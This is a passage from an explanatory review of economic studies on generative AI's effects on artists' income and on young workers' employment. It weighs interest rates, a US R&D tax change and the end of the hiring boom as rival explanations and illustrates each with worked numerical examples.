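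The average price could have fallen without artists charging less for the same drawing. Suppose clients used to place 50 commercial orders at 1,500 yuan and 50 personal orders at 500 yuan, an average of 1,000 yuan. If 200 more personal orders arrive at 500 yuan, the average falls to 667 yuan without anybody cutting prices. Most of the growth on Mihuashi came from cheap personal orders. The prices are also the lower ends of clients' budgets, not what they finally paid, and many orders were never completed. Among completed orders, the estimated rise in revenue was even larger, at 97%.

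Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the completed orders, so newcomers using AI did not take over the market. But Zhang and colleagues don't report earnings per artist. If the number of registered artists drawing anime characters doubled, a 76% increase in total revenue would mean 12% less per artist on average. Artists might also have had to work longer, since they needed almost twice as many orders to earn the same amount.

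The statistical evidence is weak because it compares only one affected category with one other category. The published standard errors are almost exactly zero, which is the problem Alvarez and colleagues described for a single treated group. A new anime series or game that made people want character portraits would produce the same result. The data end in February 2023, too early to show whether clients later stopped ordering and made the pictures themselves.

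The same generator had a different effect on Pixiv, a Japanese website where artists post anime-style work to attract attention, subscribers and commissions. Kim, Jin and Lee compared illustrators with comic artists in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026), because the generators of 2022 had trouble keeping a character consistent from panel to panel. In November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations were AI-made, compared with 4% of comics. Established illustrators then posted 10% less than comic artists, and those who linked to commercial websites posted 14% less.

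Artists on Pixiv compete for viewers' attention as stock photographers compete for downloads. Newcomers who used AI to make illustrations uploaded about 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Bookmarks per illustration fell. Artists also reduced their posting more if they drew characters from a franchise, such as a popular game, that had many AI-made pictures. A general loss of interest in illustration would not explain that pattern. However, Kim and colleagues don't measure income, and some illustrators may have posted less because they were busy with paid commissions.

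Artists can also withdraw for reasons other than competition. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found that digital artists on the art website DeviantArt published 21% fewer works than craft artists after the site introduced an image generator. But the site had also begun including members' work in AI training data by default, so some artists may have stopped posting to protect their work.

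Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who had published before language models released more e-books from 2024 onwards, rather than cutting back. The study has no comparison group of authors unexposed to AI, and it measures output, not income. Authors may have published more because AI saved them time, or because each book earned less and they needed to publish more to compensate.

### Earnings of artists in the United States

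*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025; published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026) examines whole occupations instead of single websites. It compares US artistic occupations with higher and lower exposure to language models from 2017 to 2024. Exposure scores range from 0.04 for dancers to 0.70 for music directors and composers, according to Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*.

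Payroll data showed no clear effect on earnings. A household survey, which also covers freelancers, showed a modest rise for more exposed artists in 2023 that partly faded in 2024. Some estimates for employment in 2023 were negative, but they varied with the method.

Hours worked rose more clearly than earnings. If an artist's annual income stays at $40,000 but her hours increase from 1,600 to 1,700, her hourly income falls about 6%, from $25.00 to $23.53. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be spending more time on experiments and revisions. But hours began to rise in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in late November that year, so part of the increase probably has another cause.

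The exposure scores cover only language models, as in Siddiq and Zhang's study, so artists who lose work to image generators may count as less exposed, which would hide part of AI's effect. The household survey also stops counting people as artists once they change occupation. Makridis warns that the results don't rule out displacement and that employers and clients may cut staff or contracts before they cut pay.

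### Stock images, commissions and whole occupations

The three studies' findings differ partly because they measure different kinds of income. A stock image is finished before anyone buys it, so an AI-made image can replace it directly. On Mihuashi, a client orders a particular character and usually asks for changes, which the leaked model couldn't easily make without an artist. Cheap AI images may also have encouraged people to commission characters. The data for US artists combine income from these markets with income from salaries, performances and many other sources.

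A hypothetical illustrator earns $30,000 a year: $3,000 from stock images, $7,000 from commissions and $20,000 from a part-time job in a design studio. Her stock income falls by $840, or 28%, the same percentage as Goldberg's estimate for sales of human-made images. Her income from commissions grows by $700, or 10%. Her total income therefore falls by $140, or about 0.5%, which is far too little for a national survey to detect. A photographer who earns only from stock images would lose 28%, but there may be too few such people to change the average for American artists.

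## Interest rates, the post-pandemic downturn and the date of ChatGPT's launch

National job statistics are not affected by the fee changes and growing catalogues that complicate studies of freelancers and artists, but they do reflect changes in the wider economy. US companies hired heavily after the first pandemic lockdowns, while interest rates were close to zero. Demand for workers then began to weaken in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) shows that job postings rose through 2021, peaked around the second quarter of 2022, fell throughout 2023 and began to recover in early 2024.

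| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | US companies lose the immediate tax deduction for research costs, including software development |
| March 2022 | The Federal Reserve starts to raise interest rates from near zero |
| Spring 2022 | US job postings peak |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| July 2023 | The Federal Reserve's policy rate peaks at 5.25% to 5.5% |
| September 2024 | The Federal Reserve starts to cut rates |
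| July 2025 | Congress restores the deduction for research done in the United States |
| October 2025 | The policy rate is about 4% after further cuts |

ChatGPT came out eight months into the steepest rise in interest rates in four decades. A difference-in-differences study that uses November 2022 as its cutoff therefore compares a period of mostly low rates with one of high rates. Any extra harm that higher rates did to occupations exposed to AI would count as an effect of AI. Such harm is plausible because technology companies had expanded more than most during the boom and so had more hiring to reverse. Many also depend on investors who wait years for a profit, and higher rates make waiting more expensive.

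### The tax change on software research

The tax change is a narrower rival explanation, because it made software developers in particular more expensive to employ. Rebecca Lester of Stanford told SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute, that Congress wrote it into the 2017 tax law "simply to make the math work". Legislators delayed it until 2022 and expected to repeal it before then, but did not repeal it in time.

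Until 2022, a company could deduct a developer's whole salary from its taxable profit in the year it paid her. The new rule spread the deduction over six years, with 10% in the first year, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the last. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* gives the example of a company that spends all of its $1 million revenue on developers. It had no taxable profit in 2021, but in 2022 it could deduct only $100,000 of their pay, so it owed 21% corporate tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000.

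*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) provides the best evidence on how companies responded. It compares companies whose financial year ends in December, which came under the rule for their 2022 accounts, with companies whose year ends in September, October or November, which had one more year under the old rule. The December companies cut research spending by an average of 4.5% relative to the others, and the most research-intensive among them cut it by 11.6%. Companies with little cash cut research, while those with more cash mostly maintained it and bought back fewer of their own shares.

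This comparison separates the tax's effect from those of AI and interest rates better than most, since both groups faced almost the same economy. Their financial years don't match exactly, so the December companies' 2022 accounts include up to three more months of high rates. But the gap in research spending opened in the first quarter of 2022, before higher rates could have had much effect.

Cowx and colleagues measured research spending, so their estimate doesn't show how many jobs were lost. Some of the cut probably fell on hiring, since they cite research showing that wages make up half or more of research budgets. Their data cover only listed companies. The evidence for small businesses is testimony, such as a letter to Congress, quoted by Thomson Reuters, in which owners wrote that many of them had frozen hiring and some were considering layoffs. The owners were lobbying for repeal,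 so they had reason to stress the damage. Press accounts such as Quartz's explain why the rule would discourage hiring but don't measure whether it did. Frank and colleagues also mention the tax as a possible cause of the downturn in exposed jobs, but call it a hypothesis because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment.

The rule did the most harm to companies that were short of cash. For the average company in Cowx and colleagues' sample, which spends $304 million a year on research, spreading out the deduction lowered its value by $10.8 million, or 3.6% of the spending, but cut the first year's tax saving by $57.4 million, or 19%. A company could borrow to cover the difference, but borrowing was becoming more expensive. The tax change and the rise in rates therefore each made the other more harmful, and their effects on hiring may be impossible to separate.

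Congress has restored the deduction for domestic software development, but American companies must still spread the cost of development abroad, including payments to foreign contractors, over 15 years, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. A programmer in Poland who sells to American clients could lose work as a result. A study of freelance programmers after mid-2025 would have to separate any such loss from the effect of AI.

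### How higher rates can look like an effect of AI

Economists call the error from leaving a confounder out of a regression omitted-variable bias. Suppose that the change in income in occupation i is

ΔY_i = a + βE_i + γS_i + u_i

where E_i is AI exposure, S_i is how sensitive the occupation is to interest rates, and u_i is everything else. If a researcher leaves out S_i, the estimated effect of exposure will on average be

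β + γ × Cov(E, S) / Var(E)

The estimate equals the true effect of AI plus the effect of the omitted cause multiplied by the fraction, which is the extra rate sensitivity associated with one more unit of exposure.

In the invented example below, AI has no effect. The rise in rates lowers income by 12% in an occupation with a sensitivity of 1, and by proportionally less in the others.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Rate sensitivity | Change in income |
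|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 0.8 | 0.9 | −10.8% |
| Insurance clerks | 0.8 | 0.5 | −6.0% |
| Roofers | 0.2 | 0.5 | −6.0% |
| Nurses | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.2% |

The two exposed occupations lose 8.4% on average and the other two lose 3.6%. The gap is 4.8 points for a difference in exposure of 0.6, so a regression on exposure alone estimates a loss of 8% per unit of exposure. Sensitivity rises by 0.4 over the same 0.6, so the formula gives the same result, (0.4 / 0.6) × (−12) = −8.

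A researcher who also controls for sensitivity to interest rates correctly estimates the effect of AI as zero, because insurance clerks, who are exposed to AI, and roofers, who are not, are equally sensitive to rates and lost the same share of their income. If every exposed occupation had a sensitivity of 0.9 and every other occupation 0.1, there would be no equally sensitive occupations to compare, and no regression could separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates.

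The bias can also hide a loss from AI, because higher rates usually hurt construction, the least exposed occupational group. Only data can show whether the more exposed occupations were also more sensitive to interest rates in 2022.

### Unemployment claims from 2015 to 2025

Frank and colleagues looked for the date when exposed occupations began to deteriorate. Each month, American states report how many people are claiming unemployment insurance and what kind of work they last did. The records they used run from January 2015 to October 2025 and divide claimants into 22 broad occupational groups. For each group in each state, Frank and colleagues calculated

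risk = 4 × claimants / (4 × claimants + people employed)

The count of claimants covers one week, and multiplying it by four is meant to give a monthly figure. This probably overstates the risk considerably, because most people keep claiming from one week to the next. It has little effect on comparisons between groups, since it raises every group's figure by a similar factor.

Unemployment risk is usually lower in occupations exposed to AI than in others. The gap widened during the pandemic, began to narrow in early 2022, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. Risk in the most exposed occupations started rising months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterwards, whereas one would expect the rise to follow the release if ChatGPT had started the deterioration. The pattern looks similar with other exposure scores, including one based on use of Claude.

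The averages for four groups show how much depends on the year of comparison.

| Occupational group | AI exposure | Risk, 2015–19 | Risk, 2022 | Risk, 2023–25 | Change since 2022 | Change since 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.74 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | +87% | +19% |
| Office and administrative | 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | +22% | −3% |
| Arts, design and media | 0.47 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 5.3% | +51% | +7% |
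| Construction | 0.07 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% | +5% | −25% |

Claims were unusually low in 2022, so the later rise is partly a return to normal. That can't explain all of it, because computer workers' risk ended up above its pre-pandemic level, while construction workers' risk stayed well below its own pre-pandemic level.

The 22 groups are too broad to reveal much about writers, translators or illustrators. All three belong to the arts, design and media group, where translators have an exposure score of 0.88, dancers 0.04 and professional athletes zero. If translators lost jobs while dancers returned to work after the pandemic, the group's average might not change. The records also contain few freelancers, because they cover regular state unemployment insurance, which generally excludes the self-employed.

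### Letting the data choose the date

Frank and colleagues also used an algorithm to find the dates when the monthly series changed, rather than assuming a change in November 2022. They sorted the occupational groups into five levels of exposure. For each level, the algorithm cut the series into segments and chose the cuts that left the least variation around each segment's average. Every segment had to last at least 12 months, and a penalty for extra cuts limited the number of segments.

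All five exposure levels show breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. The three most exposed levels show another between April and June 2023. Frank and colleagues take this pattern as support for a change before ChatGPT's launch, and note that risk was flat or falling after the last break.

These dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the algorithm may have determined them. It required at least 12 months between breaks, and the two breaks after the jump in claims in April 2020 follow at intervals of exactly 12 months. The April 2022 break also occurs in the least exposed occupations. Because the algorithm compares averages, a break could mark either the start of a deterioration or the end of the pandemic surge in claims. The end of the surge seems more likely for a break that every group shares.

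The monthly series is better evidence than the 2023 break of when risk began to climb in the more exposed occupations. The break could support the opposite view, because it occurs only in those occupations, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and their risk was higher on average after 2022 than during it. But the algorithm can represent a slope only as a step, so a steady climb from early 2022 to early 2023 would also produce a break around that time.

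### Adding the interest rate to the regression

To see whether interest rates could account for the narrower gap, Frank and colleagues used the monthly risk in every combination of state and occupational group in regressions of the form

log₁₀(risk) = β(Post × Exposure) + θ(Rate × Exposure) + other terms

Rate is the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers. When the model omits the product of Rate and exposure, β is 0.261 and highly significant, which means ChatGPT's release raised risk by 82% in a fully exposed occupation relative to an unexposed one. When the model includes the product, β is −0.110 and no longer statistically significant.

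A simpler model with no term for ChatGPT reproduces most of the narrowing of the gap in risk between exposed and unexposed occupations. In this model, risk in a fully exposed occupation is 66% lower than in an unexposed one when the interest rate is zero, but only 19% lower when the rate is 5%.

Frank and colleagues conclude that a study which dates AI's arrival to November 2022 can easily mistake the effect of higher interest rates for that of AI. The regression supports this well, but it is much weaker evidence that AI had no effect, mainly because rates rose at nearly the same time as ChatGPT was released. In the data, the rate stayed below 4% before the release, exceeding 3% only in October and November 2022, and was above 4% in every month afterward. The data therefore include no month with a 5% rate but without ChatGPT, so the regression has to extrapolate from lower rates to estimate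 how a 5% rate alone would affect exposed occupations.

The full model also lets the role of interest rates change after the release, so −0.110 is the estimated effect of ChatGPT at an interest rate of zero, which never occurred after 2022. At a 5% rate, the coefficients imply that ChatGPT lowered risk in a fully exposed occupation by 47% relative to an unexposed one. They also imply that without ChatGPT, a 5% rate would have raised risk in the exposed occupation to 52% above that in the unexposed one, although it is normally far below. Neither result of this extrapolation is believable, but the two errors nearly cancel out, so the model still fits the observed gap.

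The relationship before ChatGPT also doesn't mean that higher rates put exposed workers out of work. In the full model, each additional percentage point in interest rates was associated with 26% lower risk in an unexposed occupation and 2% lower risk in a fully exposed one. The gap narrowed because manual workers did better, probably because the Federal Reserve raises rates when the labour market is strong, which is also when claims fall most among workers who otherwise lose their jobs often. Frank and colleagues warn against interpreting the interest-rate coefficient as causal.

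In the study, adding the AI terms raised R², the share of the variation that the model explains, by less than 0.001. A real effect could easily add that little, because most of the variation is between states, seasons and occupations. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, an effect that raised risk by 26% in a fully exposed occupation would add only about 0.0005 to R².

The standard errors allow for shocks that hit a whole state or a single month, but not for a lasting shock to one occupational group across the country, such as the end of the technology boom. With only 22 groups, this omission probably makes both the 0.261 estimate and the interest-rate term look more certain than they are.

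The rate cuts offer a better test. If high interest rates kept the gap narrow, it should have started to widen again as rates fell. The simpler model predicts that a fully exposed occupation's risk would fall from 14% below an unexposed one's when rates peaked in 2023 to 31% below at the October 2025 rate. If the gap stayed narrow long after the cuts, that would be evidence against interest rates as the main cause, though hiring may take a year or more to respond to the cuts.

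### Copilot, anticipation and other replies

An earlier AI tool, GitHub's Copilot, might have started the deterioration. It suggests code as a programmer types and became generally available in June 2022. Frank and colleagues reply that Copilot could have affected programmers but not office staff, engineers or lawyers, whose risk rose at about the same time. Their reply is convincing, since the rise also began before Copilot's general release.

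Another possibility is that employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over the work. Frank and colleagues argue that, in that case, risk would have kept rising after 2022 as the tools spread and improved, but it levelled off. They also cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities expected more automation but did not change their hiring plans.

The levelling off puts an upper limit on AI's effect only if the effects of other causes stayed constant. The end of the hiring boom, for example, might have raised risk in exposed occupations by 30 points on some index in 2023 but by only 10 in 2025, while AI's effect grew from zero to 20. The total would be 30 points in both years, so risk would seem to have levelled off. The early rise shows that something other than ChatGPT was hurting exposed occupations in 2022, but not that the same cause was still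 responsible in 2025.

Frank and colleagues say their design identifies timing, but they don't claim to know which cause mattered most. They say tighter monetary policy, the end of the hiring boom, the tax change and the move to remote work all began before ChatGPT. In a few states, however, including California and Washington, the risk for computer workers rose after the release, and Frank and colleagues accept that timing can't rule out AI there. Economists at Google found a similarly early decline in job postings, while a Stanford study of payrolls found losses among young workers that remained after controls for interest rates.

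### New graduates and what they studied

Many new graduates can't claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues also used about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than graduates of 2013 to 2020 did, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's launch. They also took fewer of the better-paid jobs, which suggests a weak market for graduates in general.

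The result for pay is more compatible with an effect of AI. Before December 2022, first jobs with higher exposure to AI paid more, and afterwards this premium was about 70% smaller. But the salaries are model estimates from the data company Revelio Labs, not observed pay. The regression also doesn't let the premium vary with interest rates, which is the same weakness as in the 82% estimate.

Frank and colleagues then matched graduates to three million course syllabuses. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed skills found their first job faster than before, by roughly five days for each standard deviation of coverage. This gives no sign that those skills had lost value, but the effect is tiny, and better-prepared students may choose those courses.

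### Remote work and other things exposed jobs share

Controlling for interest rates doesn't help if the cause is something else that exposed jobs have in common. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a study of British job adverts, reports a correlation of 0.82 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work across occupations. After 2022, new adverts fell by roughly 13% in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure relative to one at the 25th. But the gap between more and less exposed occupations had been changing since the late 2010s, and the study doesn't attribute the fall to AI. The American tax rule can't explain the British decline, so it is less likely to be the main cause of the similar decline in the United States.

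Comparing occupations within the same major group would remove many shared causes, since most office jobs went through the same boom and the same return to the office. It would also remove most of the differences in exposure to AI. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), Dominski and Lee measured how much exposure rose as AI improved, and found that three quarters of the variation was between the 22 major groups. Their estimates barely changed when they dropped computer and mathematical occupations, so the slump in technology jobs alone doesn't explain them. A slump in office work as a whole is much harder to rule out.

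### Comparing jobs within the same industry

Wang and colleagues removed some of the effect of interest rates by comparing jobs within industries. They used one language model to list the tasks in about 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025, and a second to rate how much AI could speed up each task. Postings' average exposure to AI peaked at 0.415 in early 2022 and fell below 0.38 in 2023.

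The average AI exposure of job postings can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they describe the same jobs with less exposed tasks. Wang and colleagues compared each quarter with 2021, grouping postings by occupation, industry and seniority. From the third quarter of 2023, the changing mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the change in average exposure, changing tasks within similar jobs for 39.5%, and the two changing together for the remaining 8.5%.

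Higher interest rates could change the mix of jobs even if AI had no effect. Suppose finance and restaurants each post 100 jobs, and average AI exposure is 0.6 in finance and 0.2 in restaurants, so the overall average is 0.4. If higher rates cut finance postings to 80, the overall average falls to 0.38. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation within each industry and averaged the results using the industries' 2021 weights. In the example, finance would keep its original weight, so the drop in its postings would not lower the average.

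This removes the effect of interest rates only where they reduce all of an industry's hiring by the same proportion. The invented example below shows finance job postings for analysts (exposure 0.8) and branch staff (exposure 0.3).

| Finance postings | Analysts | Branch staff | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rates rise | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Rates cut both by 20% | 48 | 32 | 0.60 |
| Rates cut analysts by 30% and branch staff by 5% | 42 | 38 | 0.56 |

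Finance loses 20 postings in each of the last two rows. In the last row, the within-industry method would still show a shift away from exposed work, although AI did not cause it. The method would also fail to remove the effect of a correction in pandemic hiring that fell mainly on programmers in every industry.

In the real data, the shift in the mix of jobs was somewhat smaller within industries than overall and followed the same path, while the change in tasks was nearly the same size, so differences between industries explain only a small part of the decline in exposure. The change in tasks is harder to attribute to interest rates, but employers may have begun to write adverts with chatbots, which could change how a job is described without changing the work.

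The timing of the decline also suggests that AI was not its only cause. Average exposure fell by 0.035 between the first quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023, and about 39% of that fall had occurred by the fourth quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT had been out for a month. By the second quarter of 2022, the mix of senior jobs was already less exposed than in 2021. Wang and colleagues describe senior jobs as adjusting earlier, but ChatGPT can't have caused this shift because it hadn't been released yet.

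### Signs of a later effect

Average exposure in Wang and colleagues' data partly recovered in 2024, along with postings in general. It then fell to its lowest level in the second quarter of 2025, about 0.02 below the 2021 average. The Federal Reserve had begun cutting rates in September 2024, so earlier rate increases don't explain this second fall well unless their effects were very slow.

Frank and colleagues' unemployment data end in October 2025, and they say their finding is not a forecast. AI systems have since taken on much longer tasks, often as agents that carry out many steps by themselves. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares how companies' job postings grew after Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, in autumn 2025. The exposure of a company's jobs to agents predicted the growth of its postings over the next six and nine months.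 Three older measures of AI exposure, including the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, were not significant at the 5% level once the regression included the new measure. A study that relies on the older scores could therefore miss an effect of agents even if it dated their arrival correctly and accounted for interest rates.

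## The dispute over young workers in payroll data

Unemployment claims sort workers into only 22 broad groups, and many new graduates can't file one. Payroll records are more detailed, because they list each employee's age and job title every month. The best-known study of such records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. It follows a fixed set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It ranks occupations by GPT-4's version of the 2023 beta scores and divides them into five levels of exposure, or quintiles.

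They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these companies rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed quintile. The results were different for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed quintiles | 100 | 110 |

Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as employment of other young workers. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap.

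Only about half of the 21-point difference comes from jobs that disappeared. The rest comes from growth in less exposed work, some of which may be a spillover from graduates who couldn't find office jobs and took other ones. Total employment in this age group fell by about 2%. In the extreme case, where the two groups diverged only because young people took less exposed jobs instead, employment in both would have fallen by 2% without AI, and the shortfall in exposed work would be 9% (1 − 0.89 / 0.98). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between quintiles, but a graduate who never got a first job in exposed work and took a less exposed one wouldn't count as switching.

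The gap comes from hiring. Workers left exposed jobs less often than before, and among the young, the drop in departures was no smaller in the top exposure quintile than in the bottom one. Base pay also hardly differed by exposure, although the data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares. So the loss of income falls mainly on people companies didn't hire, and payroll records can't show what those people earn instead.

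Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and say that they do not estimate a causal effect of AI.

### From 13% to 16% to 19%

The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, and the November 2025 version reported 16%. Both figures came from a regression that compares occupations within the same company, so they are not directly comparable with the 19%, which comes from the simple division above. By that simpler measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next eleven months.

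Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they switched to the new measure because it requires no modelling choices. The old measure has also become weaker. Since the first version, they have improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in some missing occupations. The table shows their within-company estimates for workers aged 22 to 25, relative to the least exposed quintile and converted from logarithms.

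| | August 2025 version | June 2026 data, same sample rules | June 2026 data, loosest sample rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quintile | −11% | −5% | −7% |
| Second most exposed quintile | −10% | −12% | −11% |

The −5% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), while the other estimates are statistically significant. The headline figure rose from 13% to 19%, while the closest equivalent of the old measure fell by half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose this in an appendix. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), also says that these estimates have become more sensitive to the specification. The most exposed quintile now shows the smaller loss, which is a little hard to explain by AI, though exposure scores were never meant to measure replacement.

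### What firm-by-month fixed effects remove

The within-company regression, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues run separately for each age group, is

log E[y_fqt] = γ_qt + α_fq + β_ft

Here y_fqt is the number of employees at company f in exposure quintile q in month t. The term α_fq absorbs the company's usual mix of occupations. The firm-by-month fixed effect β_ft absorbs anything that changes employment at that company in that month by the same proportion in every quintile, such as a lost contract or a more expensive loan. The remaining term, γ_qt, is the change in a quintile's employment relative to the least exposed quintile at the same company.

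In this invented example, a software company cuts all its young staff by 20% and a hospital expands by 10%.

| Young employees | Exposed, before | Exposed, after | Less exposed, before | Less exposed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Hospital | 20 | 22 | 80 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 100 | 104 |

Exposed employment ends 17% below where it would have been if it had grown at the other group's rate (86 / 104), even though neither employer treated exposed workers differently. With firm-by-month fixed effects, the estimate is correctly zero.

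Like Wang and colleagues' comparison within industries, this method can't remove the effect of a shock that hits only some of an employer's jobs. The fixed effects can also remove part of AI's effect. If a translation agency loses clients to chatbots and shrinks in every department, β_ft removes that loss from the estimate. The company's decline is a mediator here, so the within-company estimate can be too small as well as too large.

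The fixed effects also make the decline appear later. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply to critics, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the decline within companies became significant only in 2024. They accept that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier falls.

### Job adverts peaked before ChatGPT

They were answering two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), who argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the steepest rise in interest rates in four decades explains the pattern better than AI does. Iscenko and Curto Millet counted more than 238 million American job adverts from September 2019 to August 2025, using the same exposure scores. Adverts for the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Employment would fall later, because a company that stops hiring shrinks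 only as people leave.

They also argue that employers couldn't have adopted AI fast enough to cause the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of which had happened by June 2023. Companies couldn't build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and the version of ChatGPT with privacy guarantees for businesses came out that August. In a Census Bureau survey, fewer than 6% of companies with at least 250 employees were using AI to produce goods or services in late 2023. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was 12%.

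This argument is strong for 2022 and 2023, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues have conceded much of it. It is weak for later years, when the gap kept growing. The Census figures probably also understate how much AI could affect hiring, since they count official use by companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American respondents used language models at work by mid-2025. A manager whose staff get more done with a chatbot may decide not to replace a junior who leaves, even if the company has never bought an AI product.

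Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that, within the most exposed occupations, adverts for junior and senior positions fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022, and junior adverts stabilised sooner. If AI mainly replaced beginners, one would expect junior adverts to fall further than senior ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues haven't answered this point directly. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the data company infers seniority from job titles and descriptions, and one advert can lead to many hires or none. AI has also made adverts a less reliable sign of an employer's intentions, as Wiles and Horton's experiment showed.

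Both teams have ties to companies with a stake in the dispute. Google sells AI and benefits if the public thinks AI hasn't put young people out of work. ADP supplied the payroll data and also gives money to the Stanford lab where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, though its right to review the paper covers only confidential information.

### How a general hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

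Iscenko and Curto Millet use an example to explain how an equal fall in junior and senior hiring could have shrunk only the youngest group. An occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for one year it hires and dismisses nobody. The table assumes 100 workers at each age and retirement at 66, and uses the age groups of the ADP study.

| Age group | Before the freeze | One year later | Change |
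|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 300 | −25% |
| 26–30 | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| 31–34 | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| 35–40 | 600 | 600 | 0% |
| 41–49 | 900 | 900 | 0% |
| 50–65 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0% |

The 100 workers who were 25 have turned 26 and moved into the next age group. Nobody has replaced them, because new 22-year-olds can join only by being hired. Every other group also loses its oldest members, but it gains workers from the group below. Employment in the youngest group therefore falls by a quarter, even though the hiring freeze applied equally to all ages.

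The example explains a difference between age groups, but not the difference between exposed and less exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet say this is because hiring slowed most in exposed occupations. An equal slowdown can also produce the difference if workers enter exposed occupations at a later age. Suppose everyone enters exposed occupations at 22, after university, and everyone enters the others at 18. If hiring freezes in both for a year, last year's 21-year-olds refill the 22–25 group in the less exposed occupations, while nobody refills it in the exposed ones. Employment in that age group then falls by 25% in exposed occupations relative to the others.

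Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the rate at which workers aged out of each group didn't change meaningfully. That doesn't answer the objection, since in the example a quarter of the young group turns 26 every year, with or without a freeze. Their better reply is that they find a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, where exposed and less exposed jobs recruit in more similar ways. The sample of 18-to-21-year-olds is small and volatile. Both checks still suggest that hiring of young workers fell more in exposed occupations, but they don't show why.

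The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) offers a related explanation. US companies have been hiring little and dismissing few people, which mostly hurts those who don't yet have a job. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* adds that employment rates have lagged among young adults at every level of education. A cause that affected only office jobs exposed to AI would not obviously produce this pattern.

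### Are exposed jobs sensitive to interest rates?

Iscenko and Curto Millet report that about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed. They describe these industries as the most sensitive to the cost of capital. They also cite Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020), who found that changes in interest rates particularly affect workers whose tasks are easy to automate.

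Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained the data from that research, as Iscenko and Curto Millet had suggested, and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that occupations more exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to interest rates, largely because construction and similar work is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Work that was considered easy to automate in 2020 wasn't necessarily work a language model could do. Controlling for interest-rate sensitivity only reduced the estimated gap from 17.9 to 17.8 points.

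That answer holds only to the extent that the measure is right. The measure is based on interest-rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected the production of goods, and it doesn't distinguish younger from older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. A technology company that had hired on the assumption of cheap capital could have cut back sharply in 2022 even if it had reacted little to earlier, smaller rate changes.

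Iscenko and Curto Millet find further support in early 2020, when job adverts fell more for exposed occupations than for others, long before ChatGPT. But in the ADP data, hiring fell less in exposed occupations than in others during the pandemic. Adverts were therefore a poor guide to hiring in that period, which also weakens the inference from their peak in spring 2022.

The main reply to the critique is that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked in July 2023. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single drop in hiring can shrink an age group for several years. Suppose an exposed occupation usually hires 100 people aged 22 each year, and higher rates cut this to 80 from 2022 onward. The group aged 22 to 25 is then 5% smaller than before after one year, 10% after two, 15% after three and 20% after four, as each smaller intake replaces a larger one.

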